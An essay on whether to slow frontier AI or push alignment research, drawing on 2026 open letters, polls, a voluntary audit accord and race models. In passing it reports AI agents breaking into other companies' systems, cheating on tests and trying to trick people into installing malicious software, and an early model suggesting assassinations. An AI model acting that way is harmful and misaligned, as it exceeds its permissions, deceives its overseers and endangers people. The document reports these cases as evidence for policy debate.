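These critics objected mainly to who was asking and what the letters left out, so the episode doesn't show that a demand to slow down must lose allies. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that critics of the 2026 calls for a slowdown again warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

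Restraint could also alienate supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) describes an industry letter defending these models that appeared shortly before the July 2026 letter on pacing. Anthropic did not sign the earlier letter. In the company's reply, Amodei repeated his warnings about misuse and authoritarian governments, though Anthropic denied ever having sought a ban on open models.

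### What Americans tell pollsters

The public doesn't look like a source of backlash. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought either party was better at handling AI, so the issue has not yet split neatly along party lines.

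This support is broad, but we can infer little from it about support for a pause, because the question was about the pace of AI and not about what people would give up to slow it. Concern also varies by risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes another October poll, in which 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, with 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans holding that view.

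A coalition for slowing AI would consist largely of people who worry about work and security, and they could easily want different policies from alignment researchers. A pause in which a company used all its compute to serve customers would slow frontier development, but it would also push more AI into workplaces, which many in the coalition fear. A pause that moved compute into safety research would suit both groups better.

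### What passed in 2026

Milder measures have so far kept their support despite stronger demands. On July 28, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the tools to pace AI but, as The Decoder noted, not for a pause.

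In September 2026, the lead sponsors of frontier AI safety laws enacted in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, and to keep to it until progress on alignment had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not want the framework to replace legislation, but they expected AI to move faster than governments could.

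These sponsors won the moderate laws before they asked for pacing, so the stronger demand can't have prevented those laws, though it might still prevent the next one. A better test would be to study a state where advocates asked for pacing first, or to run an experiment that varies what advocates ask for and then measures support for an audit law.

In Washington, President Trump has opposed slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chiefs of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarizes its four layers:

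- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits. According to the text, it may make sense to put these steps into law over time, but the accord sets no limit on speed. Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* ("Two-thirds of Americans reject new data centers") reported that most Republicans and most Democrats thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the administration's approach, especially its support for data centers. A White House spokeswoman replied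 that Trump was determined to keep America ahead in superintelligence while protecting consumers.

This sequence can be read in two ways, and one case can't settle which is right. The calls for pacing may have helped audits by making them look like a reasonable compromise. Or the accord may have reduced the pressure for anything stronger, which is the reverse of the usual worry that strong demands undermine mild ones.

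Gan's model suggests that the second possibility would leave a high risk of catastrophe. In the model, three companies race because each gains from finishing first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The accord changes neither incentive. If its audits pushed every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the companies would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most they can, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a binding common rule on capability research, the risk would be 4 percent.

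### Good news and its side effects

Successful alignment work could also weaken support for restraint. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) strongly favor funding alignment work but describe several ways it can backfire. One is that good results can create a false sense of security, leading people to skip precautions they would otherwise take. They support this with argument more than data, but it could plausibly explain some company behavior. Anthropic, for example, said its guardrails made a pause unnecessary shortly before it disclosed pauses of its own.

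Another problem is that alignment research often makes products better. A model that does what its developer intends is more useful, which brings in money and interest and may speed up capabilities research. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 as an example of alignment work that adds usefulness without safety. OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, and only later to make it refuse harmful requests. When a tester of the version in between posed as an extremist who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names. Guest and colleagues propose that public funders favor work that reduces risk more than it adds usefulness, since companies will pay for usefulness anyway. They also propose that researchers share some dual-use findings only with groups working on safety.

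They also describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer 10 units of profit and brings everyone else 20 units of benefit, while an accident would cause 1,000 units of harm, 100 of them to the developer. The developer will release the model once the chance of an accident is below 10 percent, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 3 percent. Alignment work that cuts the chance from 15 percent to 8 percent therefore leaves society worse off, because it leads to a release with 80 units of expected harm and 30 of benefit. Further work that cuts the chance to 2 percent makes the release worthwhile for society.

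This argument supports restraint more than it counts against alignment research. If a regulator blocked the release until the chance fell below 3 percent, the valley would disappear, and every improvement would either help or make no difference.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

A competitor makes the valley worse. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level at the end of each round. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, from level two, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At level three, a state has mastered the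 technology and can deploy it without danger.

Each state gets −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the "enmity" between them, from 0 to 1. Each state would like to wait for level three, but the other might deploy first. Making the powerful version safer weakens the reason to wait.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at level two and the follower at level one. Each has a 25 percent chance per round of moving up. Deploying the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster. The table gives the overall danger of the race in the least dangerous equilibrium, calculated from the paper's parameters.

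| Risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy the weaker version if they tie at level two | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the follower waits; both deploy the powerful version if they tie | 9% |
| 15% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have right away | 16% |
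| 6% | Both deploy the most powerful version they have right away | 6% |

Cutting the risk of the powerful version from 22 to 15 percent makes the race about four times as dangerous. Even at 6 percent, the race is more dangerous than at 22 percent. Economists call it risk compensation when people take more risks because each risk is smaller.

The result holds only if both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, and if the weaker version is fairly safe and works moderately well, so that a cautious state has something to fall back on. It also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter rivals will deploy a very dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Milder rivals might have held back, so partial improvements are more likely to backfire. In the model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, so easing the rivalry is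 less likely to backfire than a small improvement in the technology.

Risk compensation therefore requires someone who is holding back because of the danger. A company that already releases its strongest models as fast as it can cannot become less cautious, so better alignment makes its releases safer. The companies that paused training in 2026, or held a model back, were being cautious. They go ahead when alignment research fixes the fault, as they should if the fix is thorough. A partial fix is more worrying because it may lead them to resume work that is still unsafe. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings with rivals until the findings reduce the danger substantially, or should concentrate on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

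Gan finds a milder form of compensation among companies. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But his companies raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Over the range of improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. Better safety research also reduces the benefit of a common rule that slows everyone. Such a rule removes 69 percentage points of risk at the original productivity and about 40 at twice that productivity. Measured in points, the two are substitutes here, though 40 points is still a very large benefit.

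### Which kind of progress helps companies slow down?

Safety progress can also encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go. Nothing bad happens while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a constant danger λ of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. (They also consider danger that grows with distance above the threshold.) A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

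- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing, meaning that they stay level with safety, and they race.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.
- In between, both are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

For example, let α be 2 and β be 1. If safety advances at half the top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A danger of 0.45 is below both, so firms race. If safety advances at 0.8 of the top speed, the cutoffs drop to 0.2 and 0.4. The same danger is now above both, so firms pace, because they give up less by keeping level with safety when it advances quickly. But if researchers also cut the danger of being above the threshold to 0.15, firms race again.

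So it matters what alignment research achieves. Methods that let companies safely build more capable systems mean they give up less by waiting for safety. Methods that only reduce the damage from going too far, such as better containment of misaligned models, make racing more attractive. Much research does some of both. The model also takes the speed of safety progress as given, so we can't use it to tell whether firms would fund the research that makes pacing easy.

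Laboratory evidence on such races is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, and that their choices also depended on their opponent's previous move. This fits a result from Stafford and colleagues that a capable laggard in a bitter rivalry cuts corners on safety and becomes more careful if it catches up. However, volunteers in a game may behave differently from governments or companies, and the finding is about falling behind, not about safer technology.

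### Does evidence of misalignment build support?

Alignment research finds problems as well as solutions. Carlsmith observes that people who think loss of control is a silly idea will also think costly efforts to prevent it are silly. Safety researchers can change these people's minds by showing that models misbehave and how they do it.

There is some evidence that this happened in 2026. After OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden its defenses, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Bores and colleagues also called it a "warning shot" that agents had reportedly cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing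 malicious software.

These first-hand accounts from people who became more willing to slow down are better evidence than a coincidence of dates, but there are few of them. The pacing letter appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but gathering more than 1,200 signatures probably took longer than that. Its main argument, in the text thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that automated research could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. The October polls came after the incidents, so without earlier answers to the same questions we can't tell whether the incidents changed anyone's opinion.

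It is also unclear how much credit research deserves. Altman was reacting to an attack on real companies, and a simulated demonstration might not have moved him. Researchers can more reliably explain an incident afterwards. Anthropic did this when it trained a model on faulty environments and got similar misbehavior, which gave people a specific reason to restrict that kind of training.

### Does a way out make a pause easier to accept?

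People who would reject an open-ended pause might support one with set conditions for ending it. Alignment research makes those conditions credible, because without it nobody could meet them.

Expert opinion gives this some support. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and this result alone doesn't show how many of them would have backed an unconditional pause.

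A second piece of evidence is the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right, and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A ban with these conditions is a stronger demand than a temporary pause, but it doesn't seem to have narrowed the coalition. However, AI capabilities and much else had changed since 2023, so the conditions may have had little to do with the breadth of support.

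Conditions for ending a pause may attract signatures partly because people can read them differently. Someone who expects scientists to agree within five years and someone who expects them never to agree can both sign. The Decoder makes a similar point about the pacing letter, whose signatories don't agree with each other. This ambiguity may make it harder to build support for a law, because lawmakers would have to specify which tests end the pause, and part of the coalition would then find them too lax or too strict.

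Setting clear conditions for ending an American pause also doesn't answer Trump's objection. He fears that China will pull ahead, and it still could during the pause unless it accepted similar limits. The public seems to care about this less than he does. In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders report, slightly under half of adults said competing with China was highly important for the government, while about 8 in 10 said the same of keeping AI under human control.

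## How should effort be split when nobody knows how hard alignment is?

How much a country should give up to slow AI depends partly on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. If it is easy, ordinary research will solve it and developers need little restraint. If it is moderately hard, a few extra years of research may decide the outcome. If it is very hard, no research done soon will be enough, and only a long halt helps. People who have to act before they know can hedge by putting some effort into both alignment and restraint.

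Carlsmith describes a calculation that multiplies the chance of each problem profile by the chance that people would handle it, then adds up the results. Effort is well spent if it raises this total, so a profile deserves effort when it is fairly likely and effort would change the outcome.

### Three levels of difficulty

Suppose that people have four units of effort to divide between alignment research and restraint. Each approach has diminishing returns. One unit halves the risk that the approach can affect, but it takes four units to halve it twice. (In general, n units halve it √n times.) The starting risks and probabilities are invented:

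- **Easy (30 percent likely):** the risk starts at 20 percent, and only alignment research lowers it.
- **Moderate (40 percent likely):** the risk starts at 60 percent, and both approaches lower it.
- **Hard (30 percent likely):** the risk starts at 95 percent, and only restraint lowers it.

| Units on alignment | Units on restraint | Risk if easy | Risk if moderate | Risk if hard | Overall risk |
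|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5% | 15% | 95% | 36% |
| 3 | 1 | 6% | 9% | 48% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 8% | 8% | 36% | 16% |
| 1 | 3 | 10% | 9% | 29% | 15% |
| 0 | 4 | 20% | 15% | 24% | 19% |

The best plan divides effort between alignment and restraint. It puts more into restraint because the hard case starts with the most risk, and because the example assumes restraint is as easy to produce as research. If restraint effort produced only half as many halvings, an even split would do as well as one unit on alignment and three on restraint. Both splits would leave a risk of about 25 percent, and putting all the effort into alignment or restraint alone would still be worse.

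Spreading effort across approaches works better because each approach has diminishing returns. Suppose instead that four units on one approach had the same total effect as in the table, but every unit contributed equally. Each unit of restraint would then always remove about 10 points of overall risk and each unit of alignment research about 6, so all four units should go to restraint.

This argument doesn't require restraint and alignment to be complements. In the moderate case, they are substitutes. The first unit of restraint removes 30 points of risk if nobody has done alignment research, but only 15 if a unit of research has already halved the risk. In the other two cases, neither affects the value of the other. Complementarity is a separate reason to do both, and it would apply even if we knew exactly how hard alignment is.

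Each person can specialize even when the overall effort is hedged. Suppose three units of effort already go to alignment and one to restraint. A fifth unit lowers the overall risk by 4.5 points if it goes to restraint and by 0.9 points if it goes to alignment, so the next person to join should work on restraint full time.

Someone who is confident that alignment is hard, or confident that it is easy, should put all their effort into one approach. A person who is 98 percent sure that alignment is hard, with 1 percent on each of the other cases, does best by putting all four units into restraint. The risk is then 24 percent, and moving one unit to alignment raises it to 28 percent. A person who is 98 percent sure that alignment is easy should put everything into alignment research, though this lowers the risk by only half a percentage point compared with the next best plan. Much of the public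 disagreement about strategy is therefore probably about how likely each case is.

### The case for a long halt

Yudkowsky and Soares, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, think alignment is probably hard. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that AI systems are unpredictable because developers grow them instead of crafting them. He thinks analogies with computer security suggest that alignment is close to impossible at present, and that nobody would get a second try with superintelligence. He wants an international ban on research toward it.

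His institute, MIRI, holds the same view. MIRI's *The Problem* calls human extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and MIRI wants to delay superintelligence "for as long as necessary". MIRI (2026) wrote in May that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the hope that AI systems will solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, suggests that researchers turn to AI because they doubt that they and their colleagues can solve the problem themselves. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any AI system able to solve it would be dangerous.

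Their alternative, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, is to augment humans until they are "smart enough to get us out of this mess". They believe alignment is solvable in principle, but only by people who are far more capable than today's best researchers and would never talk themselves into a plan that won't work. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research, so his view may be less strict than this suggests.

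Many advocates of a long halt admit that it is unlikely to happen but consider it the best chance anyway. If they are right about how hard alignment is, their strategy makes sense, because a plan with a 5 percent chance of working is better than one with no chance. But the strategy requires confidence that alignment is that hard. In the three-case example, someone who gives the hard case a 30 percent probability would raise the overall risk from 15 to 19 percent by abandoning alignment research.

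### How long would human enhancement take?

Enhancing human intelligence to solve alignment would require a much longer halt than automating alignment research. Carlsmith expects any method that works on biological brains to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then have to do the alignment research. AI could speed up the biology, but the enhanced researchers would still be few and think at the speed of a human brain.

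Whole brain emulation, which means reproducing in software the computational structure behind a brain's abilities and motives, could avoid that limit. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, and they would start with human motives, which might make them easier to trust than AI systems. But Carlsmith guesses that the technology is still quite far away. He cites an estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues that fewer than 500 people work directly on it, so a large increase in effort could make a major difference. AI labor could also help, though slow biological experiments would probably delay this work more than they would delay automated alignment research.

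Both routes have other difficulties. Enhanced humans might seek power themselves, and their values might differ from other people's. If they later resumed AI development, they would have to experiment on real systems and decide when the next step was safe, so they would face the same problems that a simple ban postpones.

The plan also depends on restraint lasting long enough. If limits on compute hold for only a few years, a biological program that started when the halt did would probably finish too late. Starting earlier would help, and the biology can be studied without a pause. One commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, thinks the most likely way to solve alignment is for smart people to work on it now, but adds that it would be unfortunate to get a pause and have no plan for using it. On that view, some early work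 on enhancement is a hedge that takes little effort.

### The case for serious effort on both

Carlsmith thinks that giving up on technical alignment and relying entirely on an international ban would be a serious mistake. He thinks technical work could change the outcome in realistic scenarios both with and without substantial restraint. He grants that concentrating on a ban would make more sense for someone highly confident that humanity survives only if the ban lasts for decades, but he doesn't think anyone should be that confident.

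He applies the same reasoning to restraint. Some people dismiss an international agreement because it will probably fail, but he replies that what matters is the expected benefit of extra effort. Raising the chance of a good agreement from 5 to 8 percent could be worth more than a small improvement to a research program that is likely to succeed anyway.

Carlsmith also warns against trying to insure against everything. He imagines a breakthrough that lets anyone turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence that could easily take over the world. Preparing for this might require a highly coercive global government, which would do harm in every other case. Even a very frightening case deserves little effort if that effort would barely change the outcome.

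He admits that a single scale of difficulty is a simplification, because a method that works well on one mix of problems may fail on another. Interpretability, for instance, might be decisive if researchers can learn to read a model's goals from its internal activity and nearly useless if they can't. This is a reason to hedge among alignment methods too.

### The case for pressing ahead

Some people would put much less effort into restraint because they think alignment is tractable. Belrose's 2023 argument against a pause relied partly on this view. But in the three-case example, even an optimist who gives the easy case 70 percent probability, the moderate case 25 and the hard case 5 would lower the risk from 12 to 9 percent by moving one unit of effort from alignment to restraint.

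That person might still reject restraint if its other downsides outweigh those 3 points. One is delay, which Bostrom measures in deaths that safe superintelligence might have prevented. Another is slower learning about AI's harms. Joshua Gans (2024) finds that the case for delaying AI adoption depends on how regulators learn about those harms. If they learn from real use, faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption. This argument is reasonable for harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs, but it applies poorly to loss of control, which nobody could reverse.

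The remaining risk is that a rival takes the lead. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by scaling quickly and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, writing the same year, proposed waiting until the United States was clearly going to win and then offering China a deal. Both plans put winning before any restraint on rivals. Amodei now wants to slow frontier AI development, but the worry about rivals remains.

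Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have often been unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian countries gain lasting power, and he doubts that anyone can safely ignore the possibility. He also worries that enforcing restraint worldwide could concentrate power dangerously. These harms could outweigh a small reduction in risk. For someone who thinks all three cases are about equally likely, though, the first unit of restraint removes 16 points of risk, and the harms seem less likely to outweigh that.

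Part of the disagreement may be about forecasts. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi observes that opponents of the July 2026 letter on pacing want AI to go fast, but by "fast" they mean something well short of the explosive growth the signatories fear. He thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as quickly as the opponents do. If so, a rule that applied only during explosive growth would never take effect in the future the opponents expect.

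### A ceiling that lets delay grow

Governments could avoid guessing how hard alignment is by adopting a rule that adjusts to how hard it turns out to be. Gan compares a risk ceiling with fixed compute shares. The ceiling caps the monthly hazard, so the company has to slow down for longer if safety research is weak. With fixed shares, such as 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the company keeps to the same schedule in that case but has less protection.

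Gan sets both rules so that they use 12 months of lead at the safety productivity he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. He then lowers that productivity. The changes in risk below are percentage-point differences from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Safety productivity (fitted value = 1) | Lead used by the ceiling | Change in risk with the ceiling | Lead used by fixed shares | Change in risk with fixed shares |
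|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | −10.5 | 12 months | −58.6 |
| 0.5 | 25 months | +6.6 | 12 months | −34.7 |
| 0.25 | 52 months | +20.1 | 12 months | −15.3 |

The ceiling adjusts the delay as a hedger would want, but it raises the total risk because it limits the hazard in each month and not the number of months. In this scenario the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, so the chance of catastrophe can reach 77 percent over 30 months and 97 percent over 70. With the three rows weighted 30, 40 and 30 percent, fixed shares lower the risk by 36 points on average, while the ceiling raises it by about 5.5 points.

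Part of this result comes from the ceiling taking effect late. Gan's version doesn't constrain the company until its hazard reaches the limit, which at the fitted productivity happens around month 13 of an 18-month takeoff, when little time remains to use new knowledge. Fixed shares move compute into safety research from the start. The ceiling does slightly better than fixed shares if safety research becomes more productive as models improve, or if it speeds up as total compute grows. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point rise in risk to a 74-point fall.

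The comparison also depends on Gan's choice to rescale the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk, however weak the research. If the models stay equally dangerous instead, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent. The ceiling then lowers that risk to 88.1 percent but uses about 33 months of lead, still far more than the scenario's 12.

A better hedge would probably combine the two rules, with a guaranteed share of compute for safety from the start and a limit that tightens if research disappoints. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would bound total risk directly, though it would run into the same deadline. Fixed shares also raise the risk if safety research has no effect.

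### Adaptive speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that doesn't know whether a technology is dangerous and learns in two ways. Scaling up the technology reveals its effects but can't be undone. Waiting also reveals some of them but delays the benefits.

For example, suppose that the next level of AI would bring gains of 10 if it is safe and damage of 20 if it isn't, and that the chance of danger is 30 percent. Going ahead now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If developers could find out which is true by waiting a year, they could go ahead only when it is safe. That is worth 7, or 6.3 if outcomes a year later count for 10 percent less. If safety research during the year also made half of the dangerous cases safe, waiting would be worth about 7.7. If developers learned nothing and fixed nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 0.9, slightly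 less than going ahead.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that decides how fast to scale up. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harm to society or gains more from success. They show that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up if it ran the firm itself, using only the information it has, then bans anything faster and allows anything slower. The limit rises as good news arrives and stays the same after bad news.

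The worst case is a firm that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. If it goes as fast as the limit allows, it follows the regulator's best path. A better-informed firm may hold back, and since it is more willing to take risks than society is, its caution can only help. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the firm knows or how reckless it is. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2025), reaches a similar result for a quantity limit that changes over time, and finds that worst-case outcomes without such regulation can be arbitrarily bad.

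They also show that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters for restraint because a firm that expects a rule to change has a reason to behave strategically until it does.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to safety research by letting a dangerous technology become safe over time, perhaps more slowly at higher levels. Waiting then gives the regulator time to learn about the danger and researchers time to reduce it. The limit would rise sooner if alignment proved easy and later if it proved hard, so nobody would have to decide in advance how hard it is.

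The regulator still has to judge the danger to set the limit, and the model doesn't include a rival who ignores that limit. The limit would stay low longest if alignment is hard, which would also give a rival the most time to catch up.
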